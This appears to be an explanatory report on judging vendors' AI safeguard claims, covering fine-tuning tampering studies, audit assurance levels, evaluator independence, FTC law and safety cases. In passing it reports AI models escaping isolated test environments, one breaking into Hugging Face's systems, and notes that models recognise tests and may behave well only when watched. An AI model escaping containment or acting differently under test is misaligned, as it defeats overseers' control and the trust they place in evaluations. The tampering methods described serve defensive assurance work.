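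A filtered model that can't answer a question from memory can still answer it if someone supplies a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding Circuit Breaking to a filtered model largely prevented this, so the two defences complement each other, but none of the defences they tested withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. This weakness matters less when the passage itself contains the dangerous information, because the attacker could just read it, and more when the model can work out something from the passage that the attacker couldn't.

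Filtering also works only for some kinds of harm. Two other teams removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise facts because they come from a small number of documents, but that a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or to agree to a harmful request. Casper and colleagues add that filtering out a whole scientific field seems to last better than filtering out a niche topic.

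This is awkward for the vendor of the example system, whose claim about harmful text covers ten listed poisons. Deleting every document about those ten might leave enough general toxicology for the model to infer the missing information. Deleting all of toxicology would probably make the safeguard last longer, but would make the assistant useless to a hospital.

### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

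Developers have often reported that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers have found that the best of them withstand several hundred. The results differ partly because each team chose its own attacks and measurements. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) therefore applied the same tests to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of these were versions of one Llama model with added defences, including TAR.

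They applied nine kinds of tampering to each model, some malicious and some the sort of fine-tuning an ordinary company might do. For each of the 189 combinations of model and tampering, a program tried 40 settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful. Harmfulness was a score from 0 to 1 for how willingly, specifically and convincingly the model answered harmful requests.

Settings that reduced the model's general ability by more than 10% didn't count. Without this rule, the search could produce models that seemed dangerous because they agreed to everything, but knew too little to be much help to a criminal. When the search optimized for harmfulness alone, one model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 59% to 18%.

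Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after at least one kind of tampering. The larger models without added defences reached 0.86 to 0.90. Tampering doesn't fully explain these scores, since one Mistral model scored 0.64 before any tampering. The TAR defence lowered the highest harmfulness score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the protected model's general-knowledge score was about 0.18 before the attack, compared with 0.45 for the original model.

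Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three models, with similar results. Two of the defences ruined the Llama models' general knowledge and still left them harmful after an attack. Some defences did better when the team weakened one of the attacks to at most 64 steps and 2% harmful examples. After careful tuning, one called Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Against that attack at full strength, no defence in this comparison kept the score below 0.82. A developer could honestly advertise Booster as protection against small amounts of harmful data in a customer's training set, at least for the first model.

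Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, but early tests on two larger ones, with 32 and 70 billion, gave similar results. TamperBench examined only safeguards that teach a model to refuse. It didn't test filtering of training data, so its results don't contradict those of *Deep Ignorance*.

### The same attack for longer

An attacker who fails after 500 training steps can continue to 1,000. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this extra training. They reviewed fifteen recent defences and found that each was designed against a limited attacker, such as one who trains for only a few simulated steps. A real attacker doesn't have to stay within those limits once the weights are released.

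The defences use two main strategies. Some try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but try to make the training wreck its general ability, so that the attacker ends up with a useless model. Testers have to measure harmfulness and ability together to judge either strategy.

Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to four models and attacked each combination at three training speeds, for a total of 72 runs. Each run used the same 9,000 harmful examples and lasted 3,375 steps, with measurements at 21 points. They also attacked the undefended models in the same way for comparison.

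In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average increase was 0.372, but the smallest was only 0.022, so some defences barely weakened. On Llama-3.1 at the highest speed, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one finished at 0.528, so by then the defences made practically no difference. Other combinations turned out differently, as these examples at the highest speed show.

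| Defence and model | Harmfulness during the attack | General ability, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine gave the attacker a model that was both more harmful and more capable. With VAA on Qwen3, the attacker got a badly damaged model, a partial success for the defender. VAA on Zephyr held throughout, but before any attack the defence had already lowered the model's ability score by more than a third from its undefended level of 0.664. The researchers can't say whether it would have held for longer.

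Each run used a single random seed, the weakness Qi and colleagues had found in earlier tests. This matters less here because the pattern recurs across so many runs and repeated attempts could only have helped the attacker. The study varied only the length of training, so its attacks were probably weaker than those of a determined attacker who also changed the data and settings. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that defences built against fine-tuning may not cover other kinds of tampering.

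### A claim that someone could test

For the downloadable version of the example system, the vendor could replace "tamper-proof" with a statement like this, again with invented numbers:

> After any of the nine kinds of tampering in TamperBench, with up to 10,000 steps and $5,000 of computing and data, the model correctly answers at most 30% of a published set of four-option questions about ten poisons. The 30% figure is the worst result in ten runs of each attack. Before tampering, the model scores within two points of the unprotected version on general knowledge, mathematics and programming.

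The list of modifications matters because a defence may resist one kind and fail against another. Testers should also report results at several points during each attack, so that customers can see whether the safeguard was already weakening when the test ended. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, monitors safety and ability throughout fine-tuning for this purpose.

Running an attack ten times gives better evidence than running it once, but even if the attack fails every time, the results are still compatible with a success rate of up to 26% per run, by the rule for tests without a success.

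The vendor's estimate of what it costs to remove the safeguard should include data and skilled work as well as computing, and it should be dated because computing costs fall. The forum post estimates that they fall by a factor of 1.4 a year from better hardware alone, or 4.2 with better training methods included. For an attack to still cost more than $10,000 in three years, it would have to cost about $27,000 today at the slower rate and $740,000 at the faster one. The faster rate is a simple extrapolation and could be well off in either direction. The vendor's figure also covers only the first removal, because other people can then download the stripped model for free. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

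The claim about usefulness needs several tests. TAR's loss of usefulness looked moderate on general knowledge but severe on school mathematics, so a customer who saw only the general knowledge result would have underestimated it.

### Which developers publish tampering tests

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's tampering study of its gpt-oss models, examines how dangerous an attacker could make a model, not whether the model's safeguards hold. A developer could reasonably release a model whose safeguards fail completely if the tampered model still can't do much harm. But the model's limited abilities wouldn't be evidence that its safeguards are tamper-proof.

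EleutherAI and its partners published the *Deep Ignorance* models with the code and tampering results, so anyone can repeat the attacks. These are research models, not commercial products. Customers can consult TamperBench results for several of the smaller Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, regardless of which tests the developers have published.

Statements about filtered training data are harder to judge. When *Deep Ignorance* came out in August 2025, several leading developers had said publicly that they filtered out harmful content. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked. A customer can't tell from such a statement whether the model lacks the knowledge or how much fine-tuning would restore it.

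The vendor of the example system would have to run its tampering tests before the first download, because a repair to the open-weight version reaches only the people who choose to install it. If a tester breaks the hosted version, the vendor can repair it overnight.

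## Asking who did the checking and whether it still applies

Suppose the vendor of the example system gives a customer the proof about its tool-call program, the red-team report and the tampering results. The vendor produced all of these or paid someone else to. The results may still be correct, but the customer should ask whether each checker could have seen a failure, and whether they could have reported one without harming their own interests.

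Reviewers with more access to a system are often less independent. The vendor's own engineers can see everything, but their jobs depend on the product selling. A student with an ordinary account has little to lose by embarrassing the vendor, but can't see the filter's scores or the vendor's unpublished test results.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of companies that build the most capable models. A level describes how confident the auditor can be in a conclusion, not how safe the company is, so an audit at a high level could still conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible.

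| Level | What the auditor can see | What the auditor takes on trust | Duration and rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, through its programming interface, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company says, including what it says about its training | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the system's inner workings; samples of logs and training data; safety documents; staff in several departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone | Months; $1 million or more |
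| AAL-3, high | All models and their weights, the training data, and any process or decision, over several years | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records from all the computing hardware; sites and staff, at short notice | That nobody has a completely new way to evade the checks, and that well-studied cryptography has no unknown weakness | Continuous; several million dollars a year |

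After three weeks of testing, an auditor at AAL-1 might report no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyber attack. The auditor would probably notice a glaring failure, but could easily miss an ability that takes great skill to bring out, or anything the company hid. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. This can expose a company that published only its best results.

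In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. The deepest access they knew of included versions of a model with fewer safeguards, the model's written reasoning, some internal documents and one staff interview. Outside testers rarely had more than a few weeks, and companies sometimes updated the model during testing. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. Some companies have since offered more access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI.

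The top two levels need tools that don't exist yet in a usable form. To rule out a secret training run, an auditor has to account for nearly all of a company's computing, which is technically difficult. Auditors also need secure environments that let them test a model without copying it or revealing their questions to the company. OpenMined, which develops such software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. AAL-4 would also require chips that can prove what they are running, and several audit teams that share no tools or suppliers. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if companies and governments invested soon, but marked both dates as uncertain.

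Even AAL-4 rests on assumptions. One of them, about well-studied cryptography, looks less comfortable since Anthropic and OpenAI announced their findings in December 2026.

The levels are a proposal, and many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out assessments and would benefit from greater demand for audits. The table is still useful to a customer, who can fill in the third column for any report. If an assessor tested a copy of the example system that the vendor supplied, the result depends on the vendor's word that customers use the same version.

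### Who sets the terms

Outside checks differ in who decides what to examine, who pays and who may publish. These are the usual arrangements, although individual contracts vary.

| Kind of check | Who chooses the scope | Who pays | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid assessor | The company and the assessor negotiate it | The company, in money or free use of the model | The assessor, often only after the company approves the text |
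| Government institute | The institute, within the access that the company grants | Taxpayers | The institute, within its agreement with the company and the government's own secrecy rules |
| Bug bounty | The company, which writes the rules and decides what counts | The company, for successful attacks | The finder, often only with the company's permission |
| Academic replication | The researchers | Universities and research funders | The researchers |

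OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the first arrangement in unusual detail. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the results. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications to protect confidential information and check factual accuracy.

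The contract excerpts that OpenAI published are stricter than that description suggests. One requires an assessor to get written approval before publishing anything from the work, and it doesn't limit the grounds for refusal. The outputs of unreleased models and the terms of the agreement are also confidential. An assessor who found a serious bypass before a launch would therefore need permission to tell the public. Several assessors have published reports under these arrangements, so OpenAI doesn't routinely suppress them, but readers can't tell from the published reports whether others are missing.

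OpenAI also distinguishes between testing a model and reviewing how the company tested it. For its gpt-oss models, outside assessors reviewed the company's tampering study instead of repeating it, because few organisations had the equipment to do so. The assessors recommended changes, and OpenAI recorded which it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. A review can find a badly designed experiment, but it is much less likely to find an attack that the company never tried. A vendor who describes a product as "independently assessed" should say whether the assessors tested it themselves or reviewed the vendor's tests.

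A government institute usually needs the company's cooperation, even though it doesn't need its money. Semafor reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute did test a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, before its release. Public funding also doesn't guarantee that results will be published. The US government introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release, but only a few people have seen it, according to Semafor. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it.

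Bug bounties avoid the usual worry about paid assessors because they reward people for finding failures. But a bounty may be too small to justify a serious attempt. Someone with a 1 in 100 chance of winning $15,000 can expect $150 on average, which pays for an hour and a half of work at $100 an hour. If nobody claims the prize, the reason may be that the best attackers had better-paid work.

Academic researchers can retest a safeguard most freely when its developers have published the model and code, as TAR's developers had when Qi and colleagues retested theirs. With a hosted system, researchers may break the terms of service just by testing it, and could lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbours", which are promises not to punish people who test in good faith and disclose what they find responsibly. A company can make this promise without a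 new law. But it shouldn't give researchers special accounts when they are testing its ability to spot and close abusive accounts, because they need to look like ordinary customers.

### Independence beyond the fee

A flat fee removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an assessor may still worry about being rehired. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble in other industries. In finance, regulators often start to worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI auditor with five equal clients would get 20% of its fees from each, and there are few frontier companies to take on as clients.

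Several proposals aim to break this link. Tech Policy Press published a plan in which the leading companies would pay into a common assessment fund, so that no assessor depended on a single client. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that an independent body accredit and fund evaluators. It argues that safety claims still rest "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on vendors they selected. That is slightly overstated, since government institutes and academics also evaluate safety, but it describes most of the evidence a buyer will see.

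On 18 September 2026 more than 100 people, among them the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. Press reports presented it as a complaint about lack of access. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), as the letter is called, actually begins by welcoming the companies' own calls for such evaluators, and then sets five conditions:

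- evaluators should be independent and control what they write;
- each company should use several organisations with different expertise, and let them disagree in public;
- evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access;
- companies shouldn't retaliate, and funding should continue after an unflattering report;
- evaluators should have the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees.

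The last condition would give outside testers far more than most had at the start of the year. The letter makes exceptions for customers' data and says that embedded evaluators should not replace wider scrutiny by other researchers.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that the twelve evaluation organisations in the forum are closely tied to the AI industry through their funders and staff. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, used to be OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) objects that the employment check in AEF-1, the forum's standard for independence, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also can't stop an evaluator from worrying about access to the next model.

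These are good objections to the word "independent", but they don't show that any particular finding is wrong. Almost everyone who knows how to test these models has worked with the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who recently left a company could do narrow technical work on its audit, under a lead auditor with no stake in the result. A customer can also give more weight to a finding that went against the checker's interests, such as a serious bypass reported in a regular client's product.

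### What to publish and what to withhold

Vendors have good reasons to keep some results secret. Anyone can use a published attack, including people who run old copies of an open-weight model. In biology, even a test's questions and model answers may contain dangerous information. Audits can also expose trade secrets or customers' private data. Some secrecy protects the test itself, because a company that sees an assessor's private questions could train its model to pass.

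A vendor can follow Kerckhoffs's principle by not relying on a secret design and still withhold working attacks. FAR.AI, for instance, withheld some of the attacks used in its comparison of four companies' models.

If a company controls every redaction in a report, it can remove embarrassing facts along with the dangerous ones. Customers then have to trust the company about a report that was supposed to make that trust unnecessary. If the scope of the testing is confidential, they also can't tell a narrow test from a thorough one.

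The sensible compromise is to write two versions of the report. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, and giving the public a summary of the scope, level of assurance and conclusions. The auditor should confirm that the summary is fair. In a partial precedent, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read an unredacted safety document from Anthropic and could then say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

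For the example system, the public version could state which software version was tested, the dates, the testers' access, how many attackers took part and how many succeeded. The vendor could show the working attacks to a customer's security staff under a confidentiality agreement. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would add a time limit to redactions. This makes sense for attacks because once the vendor has fixed a weakness in a hosted filter, it usually has less reason to hide how the attack worked, unless the same attack still works on other products.

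### What the law requires

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) requires sellers to have evidence before they make an objective claim about a product. Its policy statement on advertising calls this a "reasonable basis" for the claim (FTC, 1984). A company that advertises that "tests prove" something, for example, must have those tests. To decide how much evidence is enough, the FTC considers factors including the type of product, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of obtaining evidence, and what experts in the field consider reasonable.

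If a vendor advertises a claim before testing it, good results from a later red team may persuade the FTC not to bring a case, but they don't cure the original violation. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* sets a stricter standard for claims about safety features, which need competent and reliable scientific evidence that qualified people have evaluated objectively. It also treats misrepresenting the type or level of evidence as deceptive in itself. "Cannot be bypassed" is an objective claim, and "formally verified" is also a claim about the evidence, so a vendor who has formally verified only the tool-call program would be unwise to apply either to the whole product.

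The FTC applied the rule to a learned classifier in 2025. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and claimed more than 98% accuracy across all types of text from generative AI programs, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). The FTC alleged in its complaint that, in independent testing, the tool was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose content. If half the texts in such a test were written by AI, guessing would score 50%. The FTC also alleged that the developers had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing.

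Workado settled, and the FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit reports. Under the order, the company can't advertise how well its detector works unless it has reliable evidence when it makes the claim, and it must keep that evidence. The case closely resembles one where a text filter does well on one public collection of English attacks and the vendor then advertises it as protection against everything. But the FTC doesn't approve products in advance, so a vendor can't treat the absence of a complaint as an endorsement.

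Illinois has gone further with the largest developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires them to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must be able to see all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

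In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), Latham & Watkins calls Illinois's audit requirement the first of its kind in the United States. The firm expects a shortage of qualified auditors because financial auditors rarely understand AI safety and AI researchers rarely have audit experience. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the requirement covers.

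The audit also covers less than a buyer might assume. It checks compliance with the Act's requirements, which include following a safety framework that the company writes for itself. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits confirm companies' compliance "with their own standards". A company that followed a weak framework perfectly could still pass. The audit report may also be redacted. The company has to explain the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as it safely can, but the audit provisions entitle even the state's attorney general only to a redacted report.

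The Act separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The vendor of a small office assistant would almost certainly fall outside the audit rule, but the FTC's rule has no such threshold.

### When a finding expires

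A safe is still much the same ten years after passing its test, but the example system might change within a week. If the vendor updates the filter every two weeks, it will release 13 versions during the six months its claim covers, and the red team tested only one of them.

Brundage and colleagues write that changes such as new tools, relaxed filter thresholds and different rules for routing requests between models can alter a system's risk even when the model itself stays the same. They warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend that each audit state the model version, safety settings and type of deployment it covers. If any of these changes materially, the certificate should lapse or drop to a lower level until someone has reviewed it.

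A finding can also expire when the vendor has changed nothing, because attackers learn from one another and get better tools. Any of these events should reopen the verdict on a safeguard:

- the vendor retrains or replaces the model or the filter, or changes the filter's threshold;
- the system gains a tool, a memory or a new source of documents;
- attackers gain access they didn't have before, for example because the design leaks or the vendor releases the weights;
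- somebody publishes an attack that works on similar products, or a new AI model makes attacks much cheaper;
- somebody bypasses the safeguard in real use;
- a reviewer finds a mistake in the original check, such as a judge that missed successes;
- customers start using the system for something more dangerous;
- the period stated in the claim ends.

Reopening a verdict doesn't always require repeating every check. After a minor update to the filter, the vendor could rerun the old static test in a few hours and bring back human testers only if the results had changed. Adding an email tool would justify a new red-team exercise straight away, because the old one didn't cover the damage an outsider could do with that tool. If the vendor edits the tool-call program, it has to run the proof again.

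Real use can reveal things about a system, including how well it is contained, that no test has covered. For example, OpenAI reports that in July 2026 its models escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Customers can act on such evidence only if they hear about it. Fortune (2026) published an argument that the public knew about that summer's hacking failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. The Illinois Act will require developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 72 hours, but its definition is mostly limited to deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so a leaked sales spreadsheet wouldn't qualify. The contract should therefore require the vendor to report every confirmed bypass and every material change to the system, with a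 deadline for each.

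## Putting the evidence together: a worked judgement

A customer who has read the vendor's proof and test reports still has to decide what they show as a whole. Engineers in nuclear power, aviation and defence do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965.

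Vendors tend to leave out the argument that connects their evidence to their claim. If a vendor cites 1,000 stopped attacks as evidence that a determined customer won't get past its filter, somebody still has to explain why stopping those attacks is a reason to believe the claim.

### Looking for reasons to doubt

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, write each step of such an argument in this form:

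if E then (usually) C, unless R, S, T, …

E is the evidence and C is the claim. R, S and T are defeaters, meaning reasons to doubt the claim in spite of the evidence. The dots are there because nobody can list every defeater. Suppose E is the filter's clean record on 1,000 prompts. Defeaters come in three kinds:

- A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. For example, a customer gets a poison recipe past the filter.
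- An undermining defeater casts doubt on the evidence. The judge may have missed some successful attacks.
- An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the two. The judge may have scored every reply correctly, but nobody adapted the attacks to this filter.

On this view, confidence should grow as people find and eliminate reasons for doubt, an idea that goes back to Francis Bacon. A week of testing by a skilled attacker would do quite a lot to address the undercutting defeater, which another 1,000 prompts from the same collection would not address at all.

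Goodenough and colleagues suggest measuring confidence by how many of the identified defeaters have been eliminated. This is useful for tracking progress, but eliminating nine out of ten should give little confidence if the remaining one is the most important.

### A safety case for misuse safeguards

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote a case for an invented AI assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. Their main claim is that the guarded assistant doesn't raise the risk above a threshold, T. It depends on four narrower claims:

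1. The assistant could add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
2. The developer's tests give a cautious estimate of the risk, looking one month ahead.
3. If the estimate approaches T, the developer will strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month.
4. The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is in use.

The evidence for the second claim comes from a red team whose members try to get answers to a set of harmful requests. The developer records how many answers each member has obtained after each hour of work. Members keep their accounts even when the system would have banned them, but the developer adds the time it would take to get around the ban, as measured by a separate team, to the member's total.

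The developer then converts hours into risk. Clymer and colleagues do this with a range of attackers who have different amounts of patience, but the basic calculation is simple:

added risk = attempts per year × damage per success × (chance of success with the assistant − chance without it)

Suppose that novices make 20 attempts a year, each success causes $100 million of damage, and 1% of attempts succeed without the assistant. If an assistant without safeguards raised the success rate to 5%, it would add $80 million of expected damage a year. If getting around the safeguards took so long that only 1.5% of attempts succeeded, the assistant would add $10 million. The developer can compare that figure with T, which is hard to do with a finding like "testers needed seven hours".

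The figures depend on guesses. Several steps in the case are supported only by "expert assessment", and Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. Feakins and colleagues also complain that some AI safety cases attach evidence directly to a claim, with no argument explaining how the evidence supports it.

Setting out every step makes it easier to see which ones are out of date. Clymer and colleagues dismissed the worry that a model might behave well only during tests, partly because models then didn't seem able to do this reliably enough to pass safety testing. Recent models often recognise tests, so a developer who reused this step today would need new evidence for it.

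The one-month response time wouldn't suit every product either. In one simulation with example figures, the risk crossed T three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, because novices needed a long time to do anything with the assistant's help. But a confidential file can leave the example system in one email, so the vendor would have no time to react. Clymer and colleagues leave fast harms like this as an open problem.

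### How far OpenAI has got

OpenAI has started to adopt safety cases for its own models. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* described the safeguards OpenAI uses from training to public release. According to a Japanese news report on that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before staff can use it outside its isolated research environment, and another before the public can use it. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop the training or withhold the release.

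The same report includes OpenAI's claim that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. On 20 September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot despite its isolation. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started to investigate three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then paused its most capable models' training and evaluation until 1 October and added two independent barriers. The 35-second figure doesn't include the time people need to decide to stop a model, which was probably most of the delay in September.

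### The Nimrod safety case

The main objection to safety cases is that the people who write them want the system to pass and so collect the evidence in its favour. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel touched a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review*, Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 report from the official inquiry he led, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

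In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) described how the Nimrod safety case was produced. The aircraft's manufacturer spent four years on it and charged several hundred thousand pounds. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrods played no part, and few of them knew it existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, when 40% of the risks were still open or not properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

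Haddon-Cave called safety cases of this kind "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their writers argued that the aircraft was safe instead of asking what could make it unsafe. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, quotes the inquiry's finding that people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable when used properly. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", but Feakins and colleagues say the Ministry of Defence has since rejected that approach. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins take the danger of confirmation bias seriously but dismiss some other objections as based on false premises.

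AI developers face a version of the same problem. Feakins and colleagues argue that developers' safety cases mostly say a system is safe because testers found nothing wrong with it at the end of development. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made particular decisions throughout its design, and tests are only part of the argument for its safety. The vendor of the example system can give design reasons for trusting the tool-call program, but few for trusting the filter.

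Westover (2026) goes further in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so companies under pressure will get "a stamp of approval" and carry on. He objects to using safety cases to decide how fast the most powerful models should advance, and the objection is much weaker for an office assistant with a short list of tools. But it is still a good reason to let reviewers conclude that the evidence isn't sufficient.

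The best remedy is an independent opponent whose job is to argue that the system is unsafe. A company can start with its own staff. BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes asking the engineer who writes the case to record every doubt about the system, so that the engineer's bias favours finding faults. An outsider is better still, but the label "independent" isn't enough. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, and it still missed the key dangers.

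An effective opponent therefore needs time, access and the right to have objections published next to the vendor's answers. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, recommends giving evaluators continuous, employee-like access to the leading AI companies, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would be the first to work this way inside the company. For a small product, the vendor could hire one skilled critic for a week.

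### Five kinds of evidence

An opponent needs to know where each kind of evidence is weak.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it rests on | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | A stated property holds in every case that the mathematical model covers | The specification, the model, the unproved parts, and a match with the deployed version | A mistake in the proof, or a difference between the model and the product |
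| Derivation from physical law | An event can't happen under stated conditions | The law, the measurements, and a complete description of the equipment | Equipment that doesn't meet the conditions |
| Red-team null result | These testers, with this access and budget, found no bypass | Testers who resemble real attackers, tools that work, and an accurate judge | A missed success in the records, or a later attack within the same limits |
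| Successful attack | A bypass existed in the tested version | An accurate judge, and an attacker who kept to the threat model | Evidence that the judge was wrong or the attacker had extra access |
| Operating record | People noticed this many failures in this much use | Somebody looking for failures, and future use that resembles past use | Failures that nobody had reported, or a change in how people use the system |

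An operating record is easy to overrate, as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying showed. If 500 customers have used the assistant for a year and nobody has reported a leak, the vendor has learned something about ordinary accidents. But the customers might have missed a leak, and perhaps nobody has yet had a reason to attack them.

### Judging the example system

Suppose a customer asks for the evidence behind the hosted version of the example system. The vendor's file contains a machine-checked proof about the tool-call program, a report that the filter stopped all 1,000 prompts in a static test, and a page comparing the architecture with gravity. Nobody outside the company has tested anything, so the file doesn't meet even the lowest assurance level for outside audits.

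The customer can ignore the gravity page because it doesn't rule out any attack. The remaining pages have to support three separate claims: that no unlisted tool call runs, that the filter blocks harmful text, and that the whole system prevents leaks of confidential files.

The claim about tools is well supported, because the proof shows that the program never passes a name that isn't on the list. But a call might reach a tool without going through the program, or the software that unpacks requests might give the program one name and the tool another. The customer should treat the claim as proved for the program and likely, but not yet established, for the product.

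The claim about harmful text is that at most 1 in 20 skilled customers will get a recipe past the filter, given 40 hours and 10,000 messages each. This is unverified. The vendor has tested the filter on 1,000 prompts but not with skilled customers, so the file contains no evidence for a limit on how many would succeed.

Even if attackers sent messages at random, 1,000 prompts would be far too few. To keep an attacker's chance of success below 5% over 10,000 independent messages, the filter could miss no more than about one message in 195,000. The vendor would need roughly 585,000 trials without a miss to show this with 95% confidence. The other half of the claim is about how often the filter blocks harmless replies, and the file has no figures for that.

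The vendor has offered no evidence for its claim about leaks. The proof doesn't rule out leaks by email, because email is on the list of permitted tools, and the 1,000 prompts were about poisons. The program also can't tell whether a user approved an email, which is a specific reason to expect leaks. The customer should assume that an outsider can get a file out until the vendor shows otherwise.

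More evidence could change all three verdicts. The customer should start with whatever costs little and could end the discussion:

1. Ask how the system knows that a user has approved an email. This takes an hour, and if the answer is that the language model decides, the customer has found the weakest part of the product.
2. Check the tool-call program's surroundings. An engineer can try to call a tool directly from the computer that runs the model, compare the tools' logs with the program's log, and confirm that the running version is the proved one. If all three checks succeed, the claim about tools is well supported. One unlisted call in the tools' logs would refute it.
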